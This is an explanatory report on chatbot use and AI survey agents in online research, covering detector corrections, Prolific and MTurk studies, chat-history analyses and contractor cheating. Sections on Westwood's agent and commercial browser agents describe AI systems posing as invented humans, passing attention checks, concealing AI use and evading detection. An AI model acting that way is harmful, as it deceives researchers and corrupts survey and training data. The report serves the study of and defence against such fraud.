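Detectors miss some LLM users and flag some people who wrote their own answers. The true-positive rate is the share of LLM users whom a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of other people whom it wrongly flags. Both groups contribute to the total:

flagged share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

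Solving for the true share gives:

**true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)**

Suppose a detector catches 80% of LLM users, wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, and flags 17% of a sample. The true share of LLM users is (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or 10%. Among 100 workers, ten used an LLM, and the detector flagged eight of them and nine of the 90 who didn't.

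The correction estimates how many workers used an LLM, but it can't show which ones. In the example, eight of the 17 flagged workers used an LLM and nine did not, so a requester who rejected all 17 would refuse to pay nine honest people.

When few people use LLMs, the estimated share who do depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The same 17% would mean a true share of 16% if that rate were 5% instead of 10%, and only 3% if it were 15%.

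For the Prolific summaries, a correction of this kind raised the estimate only from 33.3% to 35.4%, because the classifier had made few mistakes on the texts used to develop it. It may have made more on new ones. It flagged 9% of the summaries from workers who didn't paste. If those workers all wrote their own summaries, these flags were all false positives. With a 9% false-positive rate and a 98% true-positive rate, the estimate falls to about 27%. Some of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's text, which would put the figure between 27% and 35%.

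Answers from before ChatGPT are a cleaner test of false positives. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares survey answers with language models' answers to the same questions. Four of its seven surveys date from 2021, so any answer flagged as AI-written in those four is almost certainly a mistake.

AI use is also harder to detect in survey answers than in 100-word summaries. According to *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors are designed for long texts, while survey answers are short and often fragmentary. The paper finds that patterns across all of a person's answers can reveal AI use as well as the wording of any one answer.

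### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

The Prolific team then tested ways to prevent LLM use. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summary task. They asked some workers directly not to use ChatGPT and asked others only to use their own words. Some versions showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting.

The classifier estimated LLM use at 27.6% among workers who were neither asked to avoid LLMs nor hindered from using them, and at 15.9% among those who were directly asked not to use them and saw the abstract as an image. The direct request, the image and the block on pasting each reduced LLM use, but asking people to summarize "in your own words" made little or no difference. Workers who knew that researchers were studying ChatGPT use on these platforms were no less likely to use it.

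Workers often denied using LLMs when asked. Two fairly safe signs of LLM use were finishing implausibly fast and pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Researchers identified 31 workers by these signs, but only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT. Another 31 workers admitted it without having been flagged, so checking for the signs and asking workers each missed many users.

Each preventive measure also had a drawback. Blocking pasting deprives researchers of one of their best clues about who used a chatbot anyway. The direct request slightly reduced the number of important keywords in the summaries, even in those the classifier labeled as human-written. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro suggest that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract in case it looked like cheating.

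### What copying and pasting gives away

Pasting is the easiest way to move text between a survey and a chatbot, but it can be a misleading sign of chatbot use, as the MTurk summaries showed. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that up to 45% of submissions to their laboratory were evidently the product of LLMs. In their more detailed account, 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of those answers were obviously a chatbot's work, but the 45% must also include people who looked up a word or moved their own text around. In the main study, which blocked pasting, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

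*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a stricter rule for detecting LLM use. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave a survey about drones and privacy to 250 Americans on Prolific and MTurk, all with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged workers who both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open-ended question. They also looked for text from a chatbot's interface, such as the words "Ask ChatGPT", which one worker pasted along with an answer and deleted before submitting. They also flagged anyone who admitted at the end to using an LLM.

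| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected LLM users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The three Prolific percentages represent four people, one person and nobody, so chance could explain the differences. The 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The experiment therefore can't show whether a longer survey encourages LLM use or whether a polite request prevents it.

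About 41% of the first MTurk group had IP addresses closely related to another participant's, while nobody on Prolific did. This difference is far too large to be chance. Some of the 49 MTurk responses may therefore have come from the same people or from an organized group, like the account-sharers of 2018.

Every Prolific participant denied using an LLM, including the five the rule flagged, although they were told that the answer would not affect their pay. On MTurk, 38.8% of the first group said they had used one. Such admissions are hard to interpret, since many MTurk workers in Kay's study agreed that they were language models. But most of those who admitted LLM use had already been flagged for pasting, so the MTurk figure would still be about 80% without the admissions.

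#### Blocking pasting on Mechanical Turk

Xu and Malkin tested the pasting block only on MTurk. The 27.5% in the table suggests that the block cut LLM use by two-thirds, but the researchers could no longer use their pasting rule and had to judge each response by its text and other data, so the true drop could be much smaller.

About 29% of these workers also gave useless answers, such as "yes" to questions that needed a sentence, or unrelated ones, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Nearly 14% left no record of keystrokes, which suggests that they had disabled the survey's monitoring script and could paste freely. One answered a question about a dinner guest with 72 words in praise of Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician. The block seems to have made some workers write their own answers, but it didn't make them take the survey seriously.

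#### Slower work and worse comprehension

The flagged workers typically took about ten minutes to answer the questions, compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. In the Prolific summary experiment, by contrast, people who admitted using ChatGPT finished 22% sooner than those who didn't. A chatbot probably saves more time on a long summary than on a few short answers. A requester who looks only for unusually fast workers could miss many LLM users.

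Only 67% of the flagged workers passed a simple reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, so the workers who failed had probably not asked a chatbot that question. The researchers suspect these workers used one for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

But 41 of the 46 flagged workers were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. Comparing flagged workers with the rest is almost the same as comparing the two platforms, and MTurk workers already gave careless answers to multiple-choice questions. The figures therefore don't show that using an LLM makes people understand a survey less well.

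The written answers are better evidence of LLM use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged workers named a scientist, and six chose Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Only one of the 153 other workers did. Those workers most often chose someone personally important to them, such as a dead relative. When asked the shape of a red ball, flagged workers usually wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

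Still, Xu and Malkin never knew for certain who had used an LLM. They devised the pasting rule after studying the same responses they later classified with it. The rule would miss a worker who showed a chatbot a screenshot of the survey and pasted only once, and it could wrongly flag one who drafts everything in a word processor. In a pilot, they had assigned 88 students to use an LLM or not so that they had known cases, but the students behaved too differently from paid workers to show how accurate the rule was for the workers.

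### What workers and researchers report

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on Prolific whether they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an account of the study from Stanford's business school, that the researchers surveyed about 800 people and promised that admitting LLM use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and less than 10% said very frequently.

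The 34% is the share of people who had ever used an LLM to help answer any survey. Someone who had used ChatGPT once to fix a sentence counted the same as someone who used it every day, so the share of survey answers that involve an LLM could be far below 34%.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in computer science, of whom 100 had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed LLM use in their data. This share may be too high, because researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to take the survey, or too low, because some may have had LLM text in their data without recognizing it.

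A researcher who has seen just one obvious case can answer yes. If 1% of participants use an LLM, a study with 100 participants has a 63% chance of including at least one who does. Researchers who run many studies will almost certainly encounter LLM use, and 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience said they had.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions. Nearly two-thirds mentioned a style that sounded like AI, and as many mentioned unusually fast completion, though speed didn't distinguish the suspects in the drone survey. Nine said workers had told them they used AI. About 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers, and 30% had taken no action.

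### Reading the workers' own chat histories

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the times of the workers' submissions. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had answered a question or contributed materially to an answer, whether or not the rules allowed it.

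The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers used ChatGPT on about 1% of them, with no clear increase over time, but 68% of workers used it at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions. Twenty-one workers, 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

The 1% could be too low or too high for Prolific as a whole. It could be too low because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers didn't see those chats. Heavy cheaters may also have been less willing to share their histories. But the figure could be too high because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than those who don't. The records also end before most of 2026, so they reveal little about the newer programs that can complete a whole survey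 without help.

The 68% figure is more sensitive to classification errors than the overall 1%. A language model decided which chats had helped with a survey, and its decisions agreed well but not perfectly with human judgments of 100 submissions. If it wrongly flagged one submission in 1,000, a worker with 1,750 submissions would have more than an 80% chance of at least one false flag. The same error rate would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the 1%.

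#### Why so few admit it

In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help complete a study.

Other participants took a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing it individually. They saw short lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about using AI on a Prolific study. Including it raised the average count by 0.14, which implies that about 14% of people counted it as true. This is close enough to 11% that chance could explain the difference.

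Both figures look low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, and nobody else had, the total would be 43%. Some people may have lied even in the list experiment. Others had probably forgotten a single use years ago or didn't think minor help counted. The workers who shared their chats may also have been unusual, and the 68% may include people who were flagged by mistake.

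The 11% is also well below the 34% that Zhang and colleagues found on the same platform. In their study, newer Prolific users were more likely to report LLM use, and the 2026 survey had too few people with short records. That could explain part of the difference. People in the earlier study may also have been more candid because they were promised that admissions would have no consequences.

### Which figure measures what

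| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk summaries that a classifier attributed to a chatbot | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro | Prolific summaries that a classifier attributed to a chatbot | 33% to 35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Workers flagged in a single survey for pasting or by their own admission | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on MTurk |
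| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific users who said they had ever used an LLM on open-ended questions | 34% |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers who had noticed LLM use in free-text data | 44% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users that involved ChatGPT | 1% |

The 1% figure is the most relevant for a requester who wants to know how much of an ordinary Prolific survey involved a chatbot, since it covers more than 127,000 studies and doesn't depend on workers' honesty. The summary experiments are three years old, but they are closer to the task for a requester who pays for long written text. None of these figures applies to a platform with weaker controls than Prolific's, and the MTurk results show how much worse such a platform can be.

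The damage depends on the share of responses written with AI help. Sehgal and colleagues mention a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses weakened an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, a common unit of effect size. The earlier formula for random answers predicts the same 10% reduction. If AI helped with only 1% of responses, the effect would shrink to about 0.396, a change few studies could detect.

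LLM answers differ from human ones in systematic ways. The suspected LLM answers in the drone survey covered more topics than the others but were more alike. The chatbot summaries on Prolific were also more uniform than human ones. Zhang and colleagues compared LLM text with human answers from before ChatGPT and found the LLM text more positive, particularly about social groups. A survey about prejudice could therefore understate its participants' hostility.

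### When LLM use is deception

Many workers use LLMs for reasons that have little to do with cheating. The most common reason people gave Zhang and colleagues was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many said they used AI when the instructions were unclear. Others use it to translate a question or correct their English. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 study participants who mostly used LLMs to polish their answers, not to create them. The pasting rule can't distinguish these workers from someone who pastes in a finished answer without reading it.

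The chat histories show that in 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had exchanged only one message with ChatGPT, which suggests help with a single question. But 55% of assisted submissions included material from ChatGPT in a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference. The worker has fabricated such an answer if ChatGPT supplied the opinion, even if the instructions never mentioned AI, but not if ChatGPT only improved the wording of an opinion the worker already had.

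For other tasks, a chatbot may give the requester a better product. On Prolific, summaries classified as chatbot-written kept 40% of the abstract's important keywords, compared with 31% for those classified as human. The chatbot summaries are worthless to researchers who study how people summarize, but a requester who just wants good summaries has no reason to object, except that a chatbot would probably have written them for less money.

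Researchers disagree about what to allow. Velutharambath and colleagues asked when LLM use is acceptable, and about 12% of those who answered said never, while about half accepted it for some purposes, most often editing. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey, which did not prohibit it.

A worker can't be expected to guess which view a requester holds. If the instructions don't mention AI and the requester needs only a correct or well-written result, using a chatbot is not deceptive. If the task obviously asks for the worker's own experience, judgment or ability, submitting a chatbot's answer as one's own is deceptive even without a ban. A worker who agrees to a ban and uses a chatbot anyway breaks a promise, even if the help was trivial. Xu and Malkin allowed AI in their basic survey, but workers who used it and denied doing so in the final question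 were still lying.

By this standard, most of the figures in the table can't be read as rates of deception. The workers in the first summary studies had received no instructions about LLMs. Sehgal and colleagues usually didn't know a study's rules, so even their 1% includes both permitted and forbidden help. The clearest evidence of rule-breaking comes from the second Prolific experiment, in which some workers apparently used ChatGPT despite a direct request not to, although false positives make their number uncertain. Like psychologists, requesters who buy human writing to train AI models often need to ban LLMs, because a chatbot's text would defeat the purpose.

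Bans on AI had little effect on payment in practice. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions for which the researcher had made a payment decision and the chat showed that the study prohibited AI. All 60 workers were paid. Across all submissions, researchers rejected about 0.4% of the assisted ones and 0.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the incentive formula, workers were almost as likely to lose money for honest work as for using ChatGPT. Prolific's optional LLM detector checks only open-ended questions, but more than half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer.

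## AI agents that answer surveys by themselves

An AI survey agent is a program built on a language model that completes a whole survey without a person answering. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer still opens the survey, answers some of it and submits it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the evidence, calls the use of an agent full delegation and the pasting of answers partial mediation. Most of the ChatGPT use that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific looks partial. Even when a worker exchanged several messages with ChatGPT during a study, the time between the first and last messages was typically only 29% of the time the study took.

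Full delegation could do more damage, because one person could run many copies of an agent under different accounts.

### What Westwood's agent could do

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that ran mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini model. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. For each run, the agent received the age, education, income, home state and other details of an invented person, with general instructions to answer as that person would.

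The agent took 20 attention checks from earlier research 300 times each and made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that it had "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", but passing an attention check is not the same as evading detection, since any program that reads well should pass one. Westwood also generated most of the answers without having the agent enter them on a survey page, so those trials can't show whether a platform would have noticed the agent.

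The agent never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so the trap questions that Mercer tested would probably miss it. It got suspiciously many state capitals right, about 75%, though the figure ranged from 30% for invented people who had not finished high school to 96% for those with postgraduate degrees.

Agents may also distort experiments differently from careless people. Westwood gave his agent an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy. Among human respondents in a 2019 study, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% a strike on a democracy, a difference of nine points. When the agent answered, support was 57% and 23%, a difference of 34 points. When asked what the researchers expected to find, the agent guessed correctly in more than 84% of trials.

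If 5% of the respondents were agents like this, a true difference of nine points would appear as about 10.3, whereas 5% clicking at random would shrink it to about 8.6. Researchers may be slower to question a result that is slightly stronger than they expected. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the exaggeration was much smaller, at three points.

### Ten responses in a close poll

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, depending on the poll, could have changed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Giving the other candidate a lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. He did not enter any false responses in a real poll.

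These numbers are small because the race was close. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the trailing candidate reverse the order. By the same arithmetic, 10 to 52 responses correspond to leads of roughly half a point to three points. The same number of responses from people paid to lie could also have reversed the order.

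An agent would make it easier to produce such responses on demand. When Westwood added an instruction to favor the Republican Party, the Republican share of the agent's answers about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97%. The agent's stated party affiliation hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the balance of Democrats and Republicans would have seen nothing unusual.

But the false respondents first have to get into the poll. Suppose a panel picks respondents at random from its 100,000 active members. Seventeen false responses would be about 1% of the sample, so someone would need to control about 1,000 of the panel's accounts to expect that many. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle, and thinks polls open to anyone who clicks a link are most at risk and polls recruited from random addresses or phone numbers are probably immune.

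### Five cents for the model, more for the account

Westwood estimates that the language model costs about five cents per survey, which leaves a profit margin of about 97% on a typical reward of $1.50. The calculation does not include the cost of getting an account and keeping it open.

Suppose an accepted account costs $50 on the black market. The fraudster needs 35 paid surveys to recover that money, or 34 if the model were free, and loses some of it if the platform closes the account sooner. If the account costs $1, one survey covers it. The fraudster's profit therefore depends much more on the price of accounts and how long they last than on the price of the model.

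CloudResearch also lists engineering work among the costs, and says that an agent can't pass the identity check on its Connect marketplace without a stolen identity or a compromised account. The fraudster must also collect the money, and payments to many supposedly separate workers would look suspicious if they all went to one bank account. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that good platforms limit how many surveys each person can take and confiscate the earnings of those they catch. CloudResearch and Prolific both profit from the belief that their participants are real.

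Their argument applies most strongly to someone who wants to run hundreds of accounts. A worker who already has a verified account and a way to be paid only needs to buy access to the agent software.

### Commercial agents often declined or identified themselves

That worker would probably start with a browser agent, a commercial program that operates a web browser for its user. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three such agents on the drone survey they had earlier given to crowdworkers. They ran each agent 90 times, using three versions of the survey and three kinds of instructions.

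| Version of the survey | Claude: runs completed | Gemini: runs completed | Perplexity: runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| With a request not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini's agent declined every time because, according to the consent form, the survey needed answers from real people, while Perplexity's got stuck when it could not paste. On the ordinary survey, instructions to avoid detection reduced completed runs to three in ten for Claude and two in ten for Perplexity.

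The survey also asked participants whether they had used AI. The agents answered yes in 61 of 63 completed runs, whereas every human participant on Prolific had answered no. Claude's agent filled in the optional feedback box, which most people skip or answer briefly, in six of its 35 completed runs. In one case it wrote that an AI agent had completed the survey.

Westwood got the opposite result with a question that told humans to type one number and language models another. His agent typed the number meant for humans every time. The most likely reason is that he told his model to stay in character, while Xu and Malkin used only short requests. A question about AI use may therefore catch a casual user's agent but miss one built for fraud.

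Xu and Malkin saw no agents among their human participants, but they had surveyed them before browser agents were widely available.

### How many have turned up in real surveys

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) published the largest count of these agents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms, including panels that manage their own members and marketplaces that resell access to other companies' members. Their main test, which checked for signs that software was operating the browser, flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The platforms other than MTurk provided about 4,800 responses, of which fewer than 1% were flagged, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

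Gordon and colleagues conclude that even the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern AI agents. The responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the agents that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. They also found that differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform mattered several times more than agents did.

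*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another preprint, reports much higher numbers. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests that had separated verified humans from three AI agents. Only 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed them.

If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of online workers, correcting for these errors puts the true share of agents at about 4% to 40%, depending on the platform. The 2.4% figure is doubtful for online workers, because people whom researchers test in person are probably more careful than anonymous workers and have less opportunity to consult a chatbot. If 6% of genuine online workers would fail the tests, the platform with the lowest rate might have no agents. The two preprints may therefore disagree partly because one's tests looked for automated browsers, while the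 other's also caught people who were careless or had help.

Neither count shows how common agents are in late 2026. Gordon and colleagues collected their data early in the year. Sehgal and colleagues published in October, but they measured help from ChatGPT, and they took their figure for agents (no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms) from Gordon's study. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

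### The dispute over Prolific's detector

The low count depends on a detector that Prolific built. In a test before the main study, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed the survey 25 times.

Prolific also funded the study. Two of the seven authors work for the company, including Gordon, and a third used to advise it. The other four told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them for their contributions. Prolific launched the detector as a product in February 2026. In May, its chief executive used the study to promote the company. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) offered clients twice the cost of any response in which an agent "is detected", a guarantee that does not cover undetected agents.

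Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody could verify the results because outside researchers had no access to the detector. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who studies fraud in online surveys and wasn't involved, called the study "rigorous".

Gordon objects that Westwood never compared his agent with real respondents, and that passing a few attention checks is much easier than evading a platform's monitoring. Westwood concedes the first point in his paper and says he does not claim that agents dominate survey panels. Gordon also invited him to test the agent against Prolific's checks. Westwood had published most of his code but withheld the part that submits answers, to prevent misuse. Both sides have withheld something an independent researcher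 would need to settle the dispute.

#### Why a perfect score may not carry over

The 125 AI surveys are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are repeated runs of only five agents. If the detector catches one run of an agent, it will probably catch the other 24. A detector that could recognize only 70% of the kinds of agent in use would still have about a 17% chance of recognizing all five in a random selection. These five were not selected at random, since four were well-known commercial products and employees of the company that built the detector built the fifth.

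Fraudsters have a reason to abandon any agent that platforms catch and keep looking for one that gets through. If the detector catches only one in ten of the agents in use, and never flags a person, a flagged share of 1% means that 10% of respondents are agents. The detector might also flag people by mistake. It flagged none of the 124 people it was tested on, but its true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%, so all the flagged responses outside MTurk might have come from humans.

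A fairer test would use agents that the detector's makers had never seen. CloudResearch organized a competition of this kind, the Bot Olympics, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to slides posted by the market research publisher Quirk's (2026). Some teams submit agents and others submit detectors. Each agent completes 500 surveys, 500 real people also take part, and only the MIT judges know which responses came from agents. The score gives equal weight to catching agents and to not flagging people. A later presentation by Reuben Paris describes the competition as a $50,000 challenge.

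### What would show that agents had arrived

Large numbers of agents might change a survey's overall results even if no single response looked suspicious. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (September 2026) compares Pew's surveys of real Americans with answers that Pew generated using AI. On opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an option, people chose it 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the AI respondents. When asked about the First Amendment, 98% of the AI respondents answered correctly that it guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people.

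The AI answers were also too uniform. All the AI respondents said that China had been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 62% of Americans, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026).

Such signs would be noticeable only after agents had become common. If 5% of a sample were agents like Pew's, the share of "not sure" answers would fall from 16% to 15.4%. In a poll of 1,000 people, that share often moves by two points through chance. If 25% of the sample were agents, the share would fall to 13%, which a pollster might notice. An agent designed to imitate gaps in people's knowledge, as Westwood's was, would be even harder to spot this way.

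A platform would get earlier warning if it ran the same detection tests every month on a random selection of accounts, including new ones. Gordon's study used participants with high approval ratings, so it would have missed agents on accounts that had not yet earned one. A steady rise in failures would be hard to explain by human carelessness alone, particularly if the failing accounts also completed more surveys than a person has time for. Video interviews with a random selection of account holders could help find accounts that no person uses, but a real worker could attend the interview and leave the surveys to an agent.

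## Contractors paid to train AI models

People who train AI models can earn far more than survey takers. They also sign contracts, and other contractors check their work. If low pay and weak checks are the main causes of faking, it should be rare in the better AI training jobs. Leaked documents and interviews suggest that some contractors cheat, though nobody has published a measured rate.

### What the contractors do

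AI developers get much of this work through outside vendors. SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each. Some vendors employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others, including Mercor and Scale AI, draw on large pools of online workers who complete single projects or tasks. Scale AI seeks people with professional skills for Outlier, its platform for training chatbots. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how an Outlier recruiter approached a recent journalism graduate through her university's job portal.

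Contractors write example answers for a model to imitate. They also rate the model's own answers, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more of the kind people prefer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed one rating project at OpenAI, where hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation, then critiques several possible replies and rates them from one to seven.

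The contractors look for faults such as flattery, too many emojis and claims of human experience. They flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. OpenAI is therefore paying mostly for their opinions, which are harder to check than facts.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

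On September 22, 2026, Cox followed up with *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, which draws on other internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, those projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. All three contractors said that reviewers must not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs or been taken off projects for using it.

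One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had felt no joy in the job and had "just needed a little boost". Another said that people used AI all the time and that doing so was the surest way to get thrown out quickly.

Contractors who review other people's work are supposed to catch AI use without using AI themselves, including AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. Their instructions also forbid GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, because that would teach people what to hide.

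GPTZero missed four in ten ChatGPT summaries in the 2023 study of MTurk workers, which is a good reason to distrust detectors. But reviewers can also miss AI text or flag human writing, and Cox reports no figures on how often they are right. Someone who writes quickly and often uses dashes could be mistaken for a cheater and lose the job. Keeping the evidence secret makes it harder for cheaters to refine their methods, but also for honest workers to dispute a false accusation.

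Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects, that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used AI for a task. The spokesperson did not say how many people had been removed. OpenAI did not give a detailed public reply in the article, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

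One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but that could still be a small percentage. If a project with 10,000 contractors dismissed 100, their colleagues would hear of dismissals often, but the rate would be 1%. The number of dismissals also leaves out people who cheated without being caught and includes anyone dismissed over a false accusation.

Contractors also post examples in Slack, a workplace chat program, and ask each other whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer was usually yes. But people probably post only text that already looks suspicious, and their colleagues are guessing too, so these answers don't show how often contractors use AI. The 1% rate of ChatGPT use that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific doesn't show this either, because it comes from surveys rather than this kind of written critique.

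### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

*Inc.* magazine had reported similar trouble at Scale AI in 2025, shortly after Meta bought 49% of the company. Landymore summarizes the story in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. *Inc.* obtained internal documents about a program called Bulba Experts, in which specialists were meant to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", all described in the documents as spam.

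Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers got paid because Scale could not catch them all, and that some came back after being caught. A former manager who had approved contributors' work said clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager also said the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task.

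Scale's internal guidance advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Memos also called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before customers received anything.

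Scale and its former contractors could both be partly right. Memos about spam show that Scale had noticed it, and its staff may have removed most of it before delivery even if the spammers were paid. The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and it can't be turned into a rate without the total number of contributors. How much spam reached Google is also unknown.

The documents' definition of spam includes both gibberish and incorrect information. Gibberish is a sign of shirking, but some "spammers" who submitted incorrect information may have been honestly trying to do a task they were not qualified for. The former manager also complained that many contributors were not native English speakers, which is a problem with recruitment rather than honesty.

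### The trade in contractor accounts

Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in a rich country is worth more than one registered in a poor one. This has created a black market in accounts. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, investigators from AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated systems, used false names to contact people buying, selling and sharing accounts through Facebook and WhatsApp.

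One trader claimed to obtain ten false accounts a day. Another offered the investigators an account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. They paid him the $70 and another $30 he demanded, but he then asked for $50 more and never handed over the account. Some sellers therefore defraud would-be workers, and the number of accounts on offer is not a reliable measure of how many exist.

If the $70 account had been real, its buyer could have earned the money back in two hours. Suspension would then be a weak threat, as it was for MTurk workers who could buy a new account cheaply. The risk of fraud makes a replacement more expensive than its advertised price, though perhaps not for people who already know a reliable seller.

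Other account owners hire someone to do the work and split the earnings. When the investigators advertised such an arrangement, offering 40% of the pay, they spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One said that an owner in Canada already gave him half. He said he had kept access by doing good work, because poor work led to suspensions. If that is true, requesters received good work, but any who needed a Canadian's judgment received a Kenyan's instead.

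Another Kenyan, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany said that the company had become stricter. Outlier did not directly answer AlgorithmWatch's questions, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Another person may still do the work after the account holder passes the identity check.

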